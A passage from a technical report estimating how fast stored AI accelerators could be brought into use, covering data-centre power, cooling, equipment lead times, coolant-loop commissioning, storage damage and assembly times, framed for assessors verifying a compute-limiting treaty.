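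The flow can be lower if the coolant warms by more than 10 degrees. QCT specifies up to 130 litres a minute, and at that rate 115 kilowatts would warm the coolant by about 13 degrees. QCT also gives maximum temperatures of 45 °C for coolant entering the rack and 65 °C for coolant leaving it. If the coolant warmed by the full 20 degrees between them, about 90 litres a minute would be enough. An assessor who finds pumps sized for 100 litres a minute per rack should check the coolant temperatures before ruling the building out.

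The high inlet temperature makes the outdoor equipment simpler, because outdoor air is almost always cooler than 45 °C and a dry cooler can often cool the water without a chiller. Nvidia expects warm-water cooling to reduce or remove the need for chillers in many climates. By contrast, a B200 server needs intake air no warmer than 35 °C, and many air-cooled halls use chilled water to supply air much cooler than that.

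An NVL72 hall still needs air conditioning because each rack releases 17 kilowatts of heat into the room, about as much as a typical cloud-computing rack produces in total. Lockwood describes a photograph of an Oracle installation with empty floor between the NVL72 racks and attributes the spacing to the heat that air still has to remove.

### What the site has to contain

Electricity usually arrives at high voltage, which transformers reduce. Switchgear, a set of large switches and circuit breakers, directs the power around the building and isolates faults. Batteries and generators provide backup. Inside the hall, cables run from power panels to the racks. A single NVL72 rack needs about 130 kilowatts, so electricians may have to rewire a hall built for 20 kilowatts per rack even if its total supply is large enough.

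A site with 64 NVL72 racks (4,608 GPUs) needs between 11 and 16 megawatts. Schneider Electric's *7392 kW, Tier III, ANSI, Chilled Water, Liquid-Cooled AI Clusters (NVIDIA GB200)* (2025) is a design for one hall with 3,456 GPUs, which works out at 154 kilowatts for every 72 GPUs. That is more than the racks alone need, presumably because it includes network switches and storage. At the same rate, 64 racks need about 10 megawatts before cooling and electrical losses. Those losses add 10% to 15% in the most efficient large data centres and around 60% in the average one, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues.

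If each GPU is equivalent to roughly 2.5 H100s, such a site could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in one to three days, depending on the numerical precision and the share of the GPUs' rated speed that goes into useful work. Many ordinary data halls and medium-sized factories would therefore matter under a treaty with a low limit on training.

The choice between racks and servers changes the list of cooling equipment:

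- **64 NVL72 racks** put about 7.4 megawatts into coolant and 1.1 megawatts into the air. Six of Supermicro's 1.3-megawatt CDUs could handle the coolant, with four of the largest dry coolers outside. For the air, the hall would need two or three fan walls (banks of fans that blow air over water-cooled coils) and one chiller.
- **576 B200 servers** put all of their 8.2 megawatts into the air. They would need 14 to 17 fan walls and five large air-cooled chillers, but no CDUs.

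These counts exclude spares and use the capacities that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give for dry coolers, fan walls and chillers. When it is 35 °C outside, the servers' chillers would draw about 2 megawatts, compared with 0.3 megawatts for the racks. The servers could therefore need a slightly larger electricity supply on hot days, although a building that cools with outdoor air would avoid much of this.

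The racks also need facility pipework between the CDUs and the dry coolers. Removing 7.4 megawatts of heat with a 10-degree rise in water temperature takes about 180 litres of water a second, which requires a main pipe roughly 30 centimetres across. An air-cooled hall with chillers already has large pipes, but they lead to the fan walls, so pipefitters would have to extend them to the rows of racks.

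The floor has to bear the weight of the racks. An NVL72 rack covers about 0.64 square metres and puts a load of more than 2 tonnes per square metre on the floor. A factory's concrete ground floor can usually carry this load, but a raised floor or an upper storey may need reinforcement. B200 servers weigh 142 kilograms each, so a rack holding two of them puts much less weight on the same area.

### How long the equipment takes to arrive

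Most published waiting times are for North America. *Supply chain*, by Linesight, a construction consultancy that surveyed suppliers in 2026, covers most of the equipment inside a data centre. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* gives average waits for heavy electrical equipment in the second quarter of 2025, and McKinsey's *The $7 trillion data center build-out* gives upper figures. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) cites the property company JLL's average wait for a grid connection. EconoTimes' *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity* reports the wait for gas turbines, which some sites use instead of the grid.

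| Item | Wait | Source |
|---|---|---|
| New gas turbine | 6 years | EconoTimes |
| Grid connection in the United States | 4 years on average | Lovely |
| Large power transformer | 128 weeks on average | Wood Mackenzie |
| Large generator | 100–105 weeks | Linesight |
| Switchgear | 30–40 weeks for much of the market | Linesight |
| Medium-voltage switchgear | Up to 80 weeks | McKinsey |
| Battery backup | 30–40 weeks | Linesight |
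| Prefabricated cooling module | About 38 weeks | Linesight |
| Chiller or cooling tower | 20–43 weeks | Linesight |

Dry coolers and CDUs are simpler than chillers, so 20 to 43 weeks is a cautious assumption for them. Small parts can still cause delays. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues reported in February 2025 that Nvidia's growth was causing shortages even of quick disconnects, the couplings that join coolant hoses. Contractors do much of the pipework on site, so the time it takes depends largely on how many pipefitters and welders are available.

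A buyer can order everything on the same day, so the longest wait sets the schedule. The wait for a transformer depends heavily on its size. Power Magazine reports that smaller distribution transformers have become easier to obtain, while large ones still take more than two years. The biggest take three to five years, according to The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines*. McKinsey's upper figure for transformers is only 50 weeks, probably because it refers to smaller models. A 12-megawatt site can often use several small transformers, but a site of 100 megawatts or more usually needs its own substation with large ones. A party that intends to use its whole stockpile at one site may therefore wait much longer than one that starts with a tenth of it.

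A developer training a model needs cooling and switchgear, but can do without the backup generators and batteries that keep a commercial data centre running through a power cut. If the power fails, the developer can restart the training run from its last saved copy, losing a few hours' work. Doing without generators avoids the two-year wait for them.

The grid connection is the hardest item to speed up with money. Fortune (2026) reports that data-centre companies typically ask for power within two years, but may have to wait longer for full service or accept a provisional connection. Unlike a company, a government could move one site to the front of the queue, take equipment from other projects or cut off another large user of electricity. China also makes much of the world's electrical equipment, so its waits are probably shorter than American ones. An assessor should treat the figures in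 the table as upper estimates for a determined state.

### Bare land, an industrial building and a ready hall

Building from bare land takes at least a year in almost every case. According to Epoch AI data reported by GlobeSt (2026), gigawatt-scale sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to operation. Epoch AI counts from the first visible land clearing or construction, or from the first building permit. By then the owner has usually chosen the site, applied for power and perhaps ordered the equipment that takes longest to arrive, so the time from the decision to build is longer. Less experienced builders also take longer. Lovely estimates that the building shell alone takes 18 to 24 months in most American markets.

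Because the wait for the building is so long, storage form may not affect the total time at all. A party with loose boards could buy host servers and cables during construction and assemble complete machines before the building opened. Only a part that took longer to obtain than the building, such as the NVL72's cable cartridges, would add to the total time.

An existing industrial building already has a roof, a floor and some electricity. Epoch AI assumes that fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network take 150 days from the completion of the roof to first operation. This is its default for sites it observes from above, not a measured average, and it allows more time when cooling or power equipment is missing. The estimate is fair for a party that already has the equipment. If it orders cooling and switchgear only after the decision, delivery takes 5 to 10 months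 and installation adds perhaps one to three more. xAI set up its first Colossus cluster, in a former factory in Memphis, faster than this.

A factory's electricity supply limits how many accelerators it can run. A medium-sized factory may have the 12 megawatts that 64 racks need in an efficient building. To run 640 racks, the party would need a site such as a steel mill or an aluminium smelter, or would have to wait for the grid to supply more power.

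A ready hall can remove the wait for a building, so it is valuable even to companies with no agreement to evade. TechRadar reported that in November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described having "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". He blamed a lack of power and of "warm shells" rather than the supply of chips. "Warm shells" is the property industry's term for buildings that already have basic services. Redmondmag (2025) linked the remark to Microsoft's decision to slow data-centre construction earlier that year.

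Nadella did not give the number of chips or the form in which Microsoft was keeping them, so his remark cannot be used to estimate how many accelerators were in storage. But it shows that one of the world's richest companies could obtain accelerators faster than it could find places to run them. A warehouse of unused accelerators can therefore have an innocent explanation, and an assessor who finds such a warehouse should ask when the owner's next data hall will open.

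A hall that is ready for one storage form may not be ready for another. An ordinary air-cooled hall with enough total power and cooling can take one B200 server per rack, but it has no coolant supply for NVL72 racks. A hall built for NVL72 racks may have only 17 kilowatts of air cooling per rack, enough for one B200 server. If the owner filled it with air-cooled servers, it could run about 13% of the GPUs it was designed for.

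Air-cooled halls are far more common than liquid-cooled ones, so a party with eight-GPU servers has more buildings to choose from. It could also clear ordinary cloud servers out of a hall and use the space. An agreement that gathers accelerators into declared facilities adds to the supply of ready halls, because the power and cooling equipment stays in the buildings the accelerators leave.

### Running liquid-cooled racks without a water loop

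A party with NVL72 racks and an air-cooled hall can use liquid-to-air CDUs, which use a radiator and fans instead of the building's water. Supermicro lists 180-kilowatt and 240-kilowatt models for buildings without a cooling tower or water supply. Supermicro's *Liquid-to-Air (L2A) Sidecar CDU* describes them as a quick way to upgrade an air-cooled hall.

Manufacturers differ on how many racks one cooling unit can serve. CoolIT Systems' *Coolant Distribution Units (CDUs)* lists two NVL72 racks for the company's 240-kilowatt model, while an older CoolIT page for the same model and AMAX's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 Liquid-to-Air Rack Solutions* both list up to four. Two is the safer figure, because four racks at full load would put about 460 kilowatts into the coolant, nearly twice the unit's capacity. The CoolIT unit is as wide as two racks, so two NVL72 racks and their cooling take up the space of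 four racks. The unit can draw up to 11 kilovolt-amperes, mostly for its pumps and fans.

These units remove more heat when the room is cooler relative to the coolant. QCT's liquid-to-air unit removes 75 kilowatts when the coolant is 10 degrees warmer than the room. Since the heat removed is roughly proportional to that difference, removing 115 kilowatts would require a difference of about 15 degrees. The coolant entering an NVL72 must not exceed 45 °C, so the room would have to stay below about 30 °C. CoolIT's 240-kilowatt rating is also for a 15-degree difference, so the same room limit applies.

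The room's air conditioners still have to remove all the heat. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the cooling capacity of a traditional computer-room air conditioner at up to 100 kilowatts and that of a modern fan wall at 500 to 600 kilowatts. One NVL72 rack would therefore need more than one traditional unit, while a fan wall could serve about four racks. An air-cooled hall that can run nine B200 servers has roughly enough cooling for one NVL72 rack and its share of a liquid-to-air unit, but not for two such racks.

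If a party has bought these units in advance, its complete racks lose most of their disadvantage in an air-cooled hall. The party still has to bring enough electricity to each rack, check the floor and make space for the units. If it orders them after the decision, delivery could add months. The units are therefore worth recording in an inventory of stored accelerators, even though they contain no chips.

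Meta uses this approach for GB200 racks and calls it air-assisted liquid cooling. It can place the racks, with radiator cabinets beside them, in halls it designed for air cooling. Meta had a strong reason to do so because many of its existing data centres have a low-density design that uses outdoor air. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that Meta also scrapped several buildings of this type during construction and replaced them with a design for AI. They call liquid-to-air cooling and similar measures inefficient "bridge" solutions, but predicted in early 2025 that companies would use more of them because too few halls could support liquid cooling. The extra electricity use matters little to a party that wants to complete one training run before others can respond.

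Prefabricated modules are another way to add a water loop. A factory mounts pumps, heat exchangers, controls and pipework on a frame or in a container, and contractors connect the module on site. This does not necessarily shorten the wait. Linesight puts delivery of prefabricated mechanical modules in the Americas at about 38 weeks, up from 32 in 2024. The current figure is near the upper end of the range for separate cooling equipment. Modules also need skilled factory labour, and an electrical module cannot leave the factory until all its components have arrived.

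Modules save the most time when a party already owns them. A party that also has a suitable building and power supply can connect the modules in weeks instead of waiting most of a year for delivery.

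## Preparing the coolant loops and undoing the effects of storage

Even in a building with working CDUs and pipes, a liquid-cooled rack cannot run until coolant flows through all its cold plates without leaks or trapped air. Technicians can usually get a rack fresh from the factory to that point within a day or two, but a rack that has spent years in a warehouse may need cleaning and new seals first. Gonzalez and colleagues describe the procedure for the Open Compute Project but give almost no durations. Two other documents from the project supply some, and the remaining durations below are estimates.

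### From the loading bay to the data hall

Technicians first inspect the packaging, then the rack's frame, coolant connections, and electrical and network wiring. They check that every quick disconnect is locked and remove the dust caps from unused ones to look inside. They also test the rack's electrical safety and repair or replace any damaged or corroded parts before the next step. For an NVL72 rack, this probably takes one to three hours.

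The rack then stands in a room with the same temperature and humidity as the data hall. Cold metal collects condensation in a warm room, and a 1.4-tonne rack warms slowly. Gonzalez and colleagues specify only an "adequate amount of time". A reasonable estimate is 12 to 24 hours for a rack from a cold warehouse or lorry, and no wait for one from a heated store.

Technicians next check the loop for leaks while it is still dry by pressurizing it with dry nitrogen or with forming gas, a mixture of 95% nitrogen and 5% hydrogen. If the pressure falls and the loop contains forming gas, a handheld hydrogen detector can locate the leak. *Leak Detection and Intervention*, by Berktold, Gullbrand and colleagues, describes an overnight test at 35 pounds per square inch (2.4 bar) in which the pressure should not fall at all in eight hours. It warns against using an ordinary air compressor because untreated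 air carries moisture and dirt. The eight-hour test is for coolant systems that contractors assemble on site, so an hour or two may be enough for a single rack.

Acclimatisation also makes the pressure test more reliable. In a sealed loop of fixed volume, the pressure follows the temperature:

p₂ / p₁ = T₂ / T₁,

where p is absolute pressure and T is temperature in kelvins. A loop that holds nitrogen at 1.5 atmospheres at 20 °C will read about 1.4 atmospheres at 0 °C without having lost any gas. Even in the overnight test, a room that cools by 2 degrees lowers the pressure by about 0.02 bar. Technicians therefore need to record the temperature as well as the pressure.

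If the rack passes, technicians release the gas and flush the loop to remove particles. *Guidelines for Using Propylene Glycol-Based Heat Transfer Fluids in Liquid Cooled Racks*, a 2025 draft by Yaroch and Miller, recommends flushing for at least 30 minutes at room temperature, with the liquid moving at 1.5 metres a second or faster. Technicians can use coolant for this. If the loop contains oil or grease, they need a cleaning agent and then several rinses with pure water. Flushing takes an estimated one to three hours per rack, including the time to connect and drain the equipment.

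Technicians then flush the pump and its hoses and use the pump to fill the loop with coolant. They open every valve in the loop and connect the air vents, because trapped air can stop the flow through a cold plate and make a server overheat. Once the loop is near its operating pressure, they let it stand and keep removing air. This probably takes two to four hours. Gonzalez and colleagues recommend doing the filling and a trial run in a separate room, so that a leak cannot damage equipment already in the data hall.

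Technicians can now move the rack to its final position. They connect the coolant first and vent the loop again, then connect the network and finally the electricity.

### Cleaning the pipes in the hall

The pipes between the CDUs and the racks also need cleaning if they are new or have stood empty. Crews clean them before connecting the racks, so that debris cannot reach the cold plates. Yaroch and Miller recommend starting with a coarse filter, such as one that stops particles of 50 microns (a twentieth of a millimetre), and working down to 5 microns. If all the liquid passes through the filter, two hours at each grade is enough, so four grades would take eight hours. Many systems filter only a small part of the flow, and cleaning those can take up to 24 hours.

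If contractors welded stainless steel pipes on site, the crew may also have to circulate acid to restore the metal's protective surface. The acid takes 30 to 60 minutes, but neutralising and rinsing probably extend the job to most of a day.

After the final flush, the crew should fill the pipes with coolant within 24 hours, before bacteria can grow in the remaining water. Systems made only of stainless steel, rubber and plastic can wait up to 72 hours. If filling has to wait longer, the crew should purge the pipes with nitrogen and seal them. To keep an unused hall ready, its owner therefore has to maintain either the coolant or the nitrogen in the pipes.

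### The five commissioning stages

Commissioning shows that the CDUs, pipes and controls work together. Gonzalez and colleagues divide it into five stages:

1. **Electrical inspection.** Technicians check terminals, earthing and sensor cables, and pull on the wires to make sure they are firm.
2. **Mechanical inspection.** They check the water connections, filters and pressure controls, and make sure that enough treated coolant is available to fill and top up the loop.
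3. **Hydraulic and power circuits.** They let in the facility water gradually, pausing to look for leaks. After checking the voltage, they switch on the pumps.
4. **Controller set-up.** They enter the limits for flow, pressure and temperature, set the alarms and configure how several CDUs share the work.
5. **Complete start-up.** They run the system gently, raise it to its maximum load, take a coolant sample and create faults on purpose to test the alarms.

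One to three days per CDU is a reasonable estimate for all five stages, and several crews can work on different CDUs at once. The documented parts are short. Berktold and colleagues hold the facility water loop at 1 bar for an hour while filling it, and Yaroch and Miller circulate the coolant for at least 30 minutes at start-up.

Much of this work can happen before any accelerators arrive. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest testing the cooling and its controls with electric heaters connected in place of the racks. If a ready hall passed all five stages months earlier, only the new racks and their connections need checking after the decision to use them.

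| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection and electrical safety test | 1–3 hours per rack | Estimate |
| Acclimatisation | 0–24 hours | Estimate |
| Gas pressure test | 1–8 hours | 8 hours for site pipework from Berktold and colleagues; lower figure estimated |
| Flushing a rack | At least 30 minutes; 1–3 hours with set-up | Minimum from Yaroch and Miller; total estimated |
| Filling and venting a rack | 2–4 hours | Estimate |
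| Flushing the hall's pipes | 2 hours per filter grade, or up to 24 hours | Yaroch and Miller |
| Pressure test of the facility water loop | 1 hour | Berktold and colleagues |
| Five commissioning stages | 1–3 days per CDU | Estimate |
| Circulation at start-up | At least 30 minutes | Yaroch and Miller |

A sound rack that arrives drained therefore needs between 5 and 42 hours before it can move into the hall. Most of the 42 hours is waiting, and many racks can wait at once, so pumps and trained crews are more likely to limit the pace at a large site. If flushing and filling a rack occupies one pump for five hours and crews work 15 hours a day, each pump can serve three racks a day. Four pumps would then need a little over five days for the 64-rack site described earlier, and eight would need less than three.

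### Storing racks drained or full

A drained rack needs the gas test, flush and fill on arrival, which adds 4 to 15 hours by the figures above. The work also requires an external pump, a stock of coolant and a room to do it in. If the rack arrives full, technicians can skip most of this. They check for leaks, top up the pressure with exactly the same type of coolant and let out any air. Gonzalez and colleagues say that some manufacturers ship parts full for this reason.

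Draining a loop always leaves some water or coolant in the narrow channels, where it can corrode metal or support bacteria if air gets in. The manufacturer therefore fills the loop with nitrogen and caps the openings. The nitrogen gradually escapes past the seals, so Gonzalez and colleagues recommend checking the pressure periodically during long storage and adding gas when necessary.

A rack's gauge can read zero after several years even without a serious leak, because a tiny loss each week is enough to empty it. However, air may have been inside for much of that time, so technicians need to inspect for corrosion as well as repeat the pressure test. A change in altitude during transport can also shift the reading, but it would not normally bring it to zero.

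Racks stored full of coolant can leak onto their electronics. The coolant can also freeze, and as it expands it can split a cold plate or hose. Yaroch and Miller give the freezing point of PG25, the usual quarter-glycol coolant, as between −13 and −10 °C, which an unheated warehouse can reach in a cold winter. A 55% glycol mixture stays liquid to about −38 °C or below, but technicians would have to drain the mixture and flush the rack before connecting it to a hall that uses PG25.

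The time advantage of a full rack also shrinks the longer the rack is stored. Coolant can deteriorate over years in storage, and Gonzalez and colleagues recommend draining and flushing prefilled parts before building them into a rack. A cautious operator would drain and flush an old rack too. Storing full racks therefore saves several hours per rack after a few months, but perhaps nothing after several years.

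### What storage does to a coolant loop

Most cold plates are copper. Fresh coolant contains inhibitors that protect the copper, along with chemicals that keep the liquid slightly alkaline. This protection weakens as the coolant ages or picks up impurities. Yaroch and Miller recommend a pH between 8.0 and 10.5 and no more than 2 parts per million of dissolved copper or iron. A higher metal reading means some part of the loop is dissolving.

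Coolant in good condition does little damage even over several years. In the laboratory test that Yaroch and Miller recommend, copper may lose no more than 0.2 thousandths of an inch (about 5 microns) a year. The test runs for two weeks at 88 °C with added salts and a constant supply of air, conditions much harsher than those in a cool, sealed rack. Old coolant is a greater danger, as is damp metal in a loop that has lost its nitrogen. Flakes of oxide from one part can travel to a cold plate and block its channels, which are often only about a tenth of a millimetre wide.

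Brass with more than 15% zinc can lose the zinc, leaving weak, porous copper. Yaroch and Miller also advise caution with nickel- or chromium-plated quick disconnects and prefer stainless steel. An assessor can't infer the materials from the number of racks, so the parts list has to include them.

Propylene glycol stops microbes from multiplying when it makes up about 25% or more of the coolant. Below that level, bacteria can form slime on filters and metal surfaces. Leftover flushing water can dilute the coolant enough to cause this. If the water takes up 5% of a loop's volume and technicians fill the rest with coolant containing 25% glycol, the mixture contains only 23.75%, just below the 24% minimum that Yaroch and Miller set for PG25 in use. Technicians can measure the concentration with a handheld instrument and correct it with a stronger mixture. They should not simply add a biocide,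 which can interfere with the corrosion inhibitors.

Unopened containers of coolant keep longer than coolant inside a rack, but they also have a shelf life set by the supplier. An owner who stored both together may therefore need new coolant. The shelf life matters less if the owner can buy more before the other work is finished.

Rubber seals and hoses can harden, swell or lose their elasticity with age. Yaroch and Miller suggest testing samples in hot coolant, typically for six weeks at 65 to 85 °C. As a general guide, a seal is acceptable if it shrinks by no more than 5%, swells by no more than 10% and loses less than a fifth of its strength. Some types of EPDM, a common synthetic rubber, contain sulphur that gradually enters the coolant as sulphate and promotes corrosion elsewhere in the loop.

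United States national laboratories have had trouble with seals in working systems. Berktold and colleagues describe one laboratory where cheap O-rings leaked too slowly to set off the alarms. Staff kept having to add coolant and found the cause only after a closer investigation. They replaced the O-rings with ones made of a different material. In another case, the weight of hanging hoses deformed the seals in quick disconnects. Supporting the hoses stopped the leaks without new parts, because warmth from the coolant and the surrounding air let the rubber return to its original shape.

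The case of the hoses suggests that some leaks in a stored rack will be quick to fix, but replacing every seal would take far longer. If each of an NVL72's 27 trays has one connection for incoming coolant and one for outgoing, the rack has 54 connections between trays and manifolds. If replacing the seals takes ten minutes per connection, each rack would need nine hours of work, plus the time to obtain parts that fit. For 64 racks, the work would take 576 hours, or about six days for a crew of twelve working eight-hour shifts.

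Chen reports in *The Complexities of Shipping Liquid Cooling AI Systems* that Meta tested how liquid-cooled racks age in use by tracking the coolant's flow rate, the pressure drop across the system and its cooling capacity. The tests showed that incompatible materials could reduce performance. Meta investigated the causes and found oxidised metal and silicone in hardware exposed to hotter coolant, with faster corrosion around the GPU cold plates. Chen describes the silicone as present "as a thread", which may mean a sealant on screw threads.

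Heat contributed to the corrosion in Meta's tests, so a rack should corrode less in a cool warehouse than in a data hall. However, a rack that ran for two years before storage may already have corroded cold plates, and the damage may only show when coolant flows again. Chen gives neither the length of the tests nor a rate of corrosion, so the results cannot be used to set a safe storage period. They are a reason to ask how long a rack has run, at what coolant temperature and with which sealants.

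### How damage shows during start-up

Some faults appear in the gas test, but others appear only after coolant has circulated for hours or days, so a rack that fills without leaking may still need repairs.

| Sign | Likely cause | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Gas pressure falls at a steady temperature | Loose connection, worn seal or cracked hose | Locate the leak with forming gas and replace the part |
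| Pressure drop across a filter rises | Metal flakes, dirt or microbial slime | Change the filter, test the coolant and flush again if it recurs |
| Coolant level falls without a puddle | Slow leak | Look for drops or dried residue around connections |
| Coolant turns cloudy, or its pH or metal content leaves the normal range | Corrosion, bacteria or the wrong mixture | Find the cause before adding new coolant |
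| One GPU runs hotter than its neighbours at the same load | Trapped air, a blocked cold plate or poor contact with the chip | Vent the loop, then flush or remove the cold plate |

Leak detection cables can miss slow leaks. They work only when enough conductive liquid touches them, and the water from a slow leak may evaporate first, leaving only a film of glycol and additives. Berktold and colleagues therefore also monitor the coolant level and the pressure difference across the pumps. These readings change with temperature and when staff connect another rack, so technicians need to allow for both before concluding that a loop is leaking.

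Uneven temperatures are often the best sign of a partial blockage. At a constant heat output, halving the flow through a cold plate doubles the rise in the coolant's temperature and makes the chip hotter. The difference is obvious only when the chips are under heavy load, so technicians may not discover the blockage until they load the cluster to test it for computing faults.

Filters in a newly filled system often need frequent changes, so one dirty filter is no reason to reject a rack. If the second and third filters also block quickly, the loop probably contains corrosion or growth that the first flush did not remove. Repeating the flush adds hours, while replacing corroded cold plates could add weeks if the owner has no spares.

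### The Cheyenne supercomputer

Cheyenne is an example of an ageing liquid-cooled machine that its owner offered for reuse. The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in the United States ran it from January 2017 to the end of 2023, two years longer than planned, according to NCAR's *HPE SGI ICE XA*. It had 4,032 nodes, each with two Intel processors, in 28 racks, and drew up to 1.75 megawatts. It had no GPUs, but its dense racks and water cooling make it a useful comparison.

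Tom's Hardware's *Multi-million dollar Cheyenne supercomputer auction ends with $480,085 bid* reported that the government auction of Cheyenne closed in May 2024. About 1% of the nodes, or roughly 40, had failed in the previous six months, mostly because of memory errors. Faulty quick disconnects were also spraying water during maintenance. KSL's *Have You Seen This?* quotes the sale notice, in which the seller judged that fixing the leaks would do more harm, through cost and downtime, than the expected node failures.

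heise online's *Well-used supercomputer auctioned off for 480,000 US dollars* reports that the sale excluded cables, optical fibres and water pipes, and that the new site would need water cooling because converting the racks to air was hardly possible. The lot contained 28 compute racks, 14 cooling racks, 7 water-distribution racks and 2 data-traffic racks. Their weights add up to 42.9 tonnes, which matches the 47 US tons in other reports. Tom's Hardware counted only 30 racks, presumably because it left out the cooling and water racks. An inventory of stored accelerators could omit cooling equipment in the same way.

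Jean (2024), in *47-Ton Cheyenne Supercomputer Sold To Mystery Buyer For $480,000*, reported that workers were dismantling the machine for an unnamed buyer. An NCAR staff member guessed that the buyer was a university. heise online wrote that the machine would probably never run again, and ServeTheHome expected the processors and memory to be worth more as parts because the nodes probably had no other use. No later report appears to show where it went.

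Irfan Elahi, who directs high-performance computing at NCAR, told Jean that running Cheyenne again would take a highly specialised crew. The manufacturer no longer provides fixes for its software and firmware, so the crew would have to solve every problem alone. Owners of stored accelerators could face the same difficulty. Nvidia (2025) tells customers to contact its support service when they install or move a DGX GB200 system. Its manual lists only power supplies, their management modules and cache drives as parts customers can replace themselves. A buyer with neither Nvidia's help nor experienced engineers might spend weeks learning to repair a tray.

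Cheyenne is a poor guide to how much effort an owner would put into repairs. The winning bid came to about $60 per processor, so extensive repairs made little financial sense. An H100 cost around $30,000 in 2025, and a state trying to break out of an agreement might value it at more than its price. Cheyenne also leaked after seven years of use and went on sale only four months after shutdown, so its faults are weak evidence about damage from storage alone. Even so, about 99% of its nodes had survived those last six months, while the connections in its cooling system had become hard to maintain.

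Its predecessor, Yellowstone, was reused more successfully. NCAR reports that much of the hardware went to Stanford University, about 1,200 miles away, where it provided tens of millions of processor hours a month. Stanford had been looking for affordable network switches when it learned in 2018 that the machine was available. An old supercomputer can be used again if the new owner has a suitable building and capable staff.

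### Air-cooled boards and loose modules

Most of the damage described so far affects only liquid-cooled hardware. An air-cooled server has no coolant to spoil, no quick disconnects to leak and no cold-plate channels to block. Its owner can inspect it, let it reach room temperature and switch it on. Nvidia's recommended stress test for the GB200 takes about 20 minutes, and a first check of an air-cooled server should take a similar time. A loose module with a metal heat sink is just as easy to store. A Rubin board with its cold plate attached still needs the checks for liquid-cooled parts, even if it is stored on its own.

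Moisture affects every storage form. It can corrode electrical contacts, and condensation can cause a short circuit if staff switch on a cold board too soon. Sealed bags with a drying agent prevent most of this damage, and antistatic packaging protects against static discharge.

Packaged GPUs that have never been on a board still have to be soldered to one. Their plastic layers absorb moisture from the air, which can turn to steam in the soldering oven and crack the package. If the sealed storage bag has leaked or passed its date, the factory has to bake the GPUs dry before soldering them, often for a day or more. Socketed modules don't need this baking because they need no further soldering.

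Complete servers also contain parts that age without power. The motherboard battery that keeps the clock running often goes flat after several years. The server may then start with the wrong date or lose some of its settings, which can stop it from joining a network securely. Solid-state drives can lose data if left unpowered for long periods, though reinstalling the software usually solves this. Fans can seize, capacitors in power supplies can deteriorate, and the thermal paste between a chip and its heat sink can dry out.

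These faults are usually quick to fix but can affect many machines at once. If replacing a flat battery takes ten minutes, doing so in all 576 B200 servers from the earlier comparison would take 96 hours of work. A crew of six could finish in two days and could replace failed fans during the same visit. NVL72 trays also have batteries, drives and fans, so they may need these repairs as well as the work on the coolant loop.

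Some owners sell old accelerators as complete systems. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay* described 300 racks with 9,600 used Nvidia A100 GPUs on sale for $59.7 million. By rated speed, the GPUs are very roughly equivalent to 3,000 H100s. The price was about $6,200 per GPU, including the servers, so the seller evidently expected someone to run them again. A buyer would want to know whether the racks had been stored in a dry room and when they were last switched on.

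## Installing and wiring the hardware

Once a party has a ready hall, working hardware and all the parts that were missing, it must still install the machines and connect them. Loose boards need the most work because technicians have to build servers around them. Complete servers can go straight into racks, and a finished rack only has to be rolled into position. Technicians must then run cables between the racks, whatever form the hardware was stored in.

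### Building servers and trays

To turn an eight-GPU board into a server, a technician fits it into a matching case, installs the missing parts and connects the power and data cables. A reasonable estimate is one to two hours per server, or 9 to 18 hours for the nine servers needed for 72 GPUs.

A Blackwell-generation NVL72 tray takes about as long to assemble. StorageReview reports that assembling one GB300 compute tray takes about 100 minutes, so the 18 trays in a rack would take 30 hours of labor if one person built each tray. The 64-rack site described earlier would need 1,920 hours of labor, or six days for 40 technicians working eight-hour shifts.

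Vera Rubin removes nearly all of this work. Nvidia first said a tray takes five minutes to assemble, and has since lowered that figure to one minute. Reporters from Tom's Hardware saw a demonstration in which a tray was assembled within minutes. An Nvidia executive told Fast Company Middle East that someone building a tray for the first time has a 95% chance of getting it right.

At five minutes each, the 1,152 trays for 64 racks would take 96 hours of work, or one day for a dozen people. If 5% needed a second attempt, 58 trays would have to be redone. These times are probably for finished modules and trained workers, but even a party that took five times as long would finish within a week.

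At Nvidia's conference in March 2026, chief executive Jensen Huang said that what used to take two days to install now takes two hours (CNET, *NVIDIA GTC 2026 Keynote*). He was probably adding up the assembly times of the trays, since eighteen trays take about 35 hours at nearly two hours each and an hour and a half at five minutes each. The two hours should not be taken as the time needed to bring a rack into use in a data hall.

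Blind-mate connectors make it quick to install finished trays in the rack. The 27 compute and switch trays would take between two and five hours, at an estimated five to ten minutes each.

### Moving servers and whole racks

A B200 server weighs 142 kilograms, so installers need a powered lift to raise it into a rack. It can still travel on a pallet, pass through an ordinary doorway and fit in a small goods lift. Each server holds only eight GPUs, which limits the loss if a server is damaged in transit.

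A finished NVL72 rack is much harder to move. The GB200 version weighs about 1.4 tonnes, and Nvidia lists the Vera Rubin version at roughly 4,000 pounds (1.8 tonnes). ServerNews' *Фото дня* (2026), which covers a delivery to Microsoft, describes the Rubin rack as fairly fragile and says it needs special transport and a hall prepared for its weight. The article gives an expected weight of nearly 5 tonnes for AMD's Helios racks.

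The whole route from the loading bay has to bear this weight, including any ramps, lifts and raised floors. If a Rubin rack covers the same area as a GB200 rack, it puts about 2.8 tonnes on each square metre. Racks of this shape can also fall over. A cabinet 2.2 metres tall and 60 centimetres wide, with its weight spread evenly, will topple sideways once it tilts by about 15 degrees.

Moving a rack from the loading bay, fixing it down and connecting it probably takes one to three hours if its position already has coolant and power connections. At two hours per rack, four crews could install 64 racks in 32 working hours. The flushing and filling described earlier could take longer, so a party with complete racks may have installation crews waiting for its coolant crews.

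A party that stores whole racks therefore saves labour but has fewer buildings to choose from, which matters most if the hall it planned to use becomes unavailable.

### A factory-built rack compared with assembly on site

Principled Technologies' *Accelerate AI time to value with Dell Services* (2026) directly compared the two approaches on a small system with 16 Nvidia H200 GPUs in two servers, two ordinary servers to control them, and network switches. Dell, which sells the factory-built option, paid for the test. Dell built, configured and tested one rack in a factory, and its technician finished the installation on site in less than a day. Engineers from Principled Technologies spent several days preparing to build the same system themselves, then four days assembling it.

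| Task | Factory-built rack (hours:minutes) | Assembly on site (hours:minutes) |
|---|---|---|
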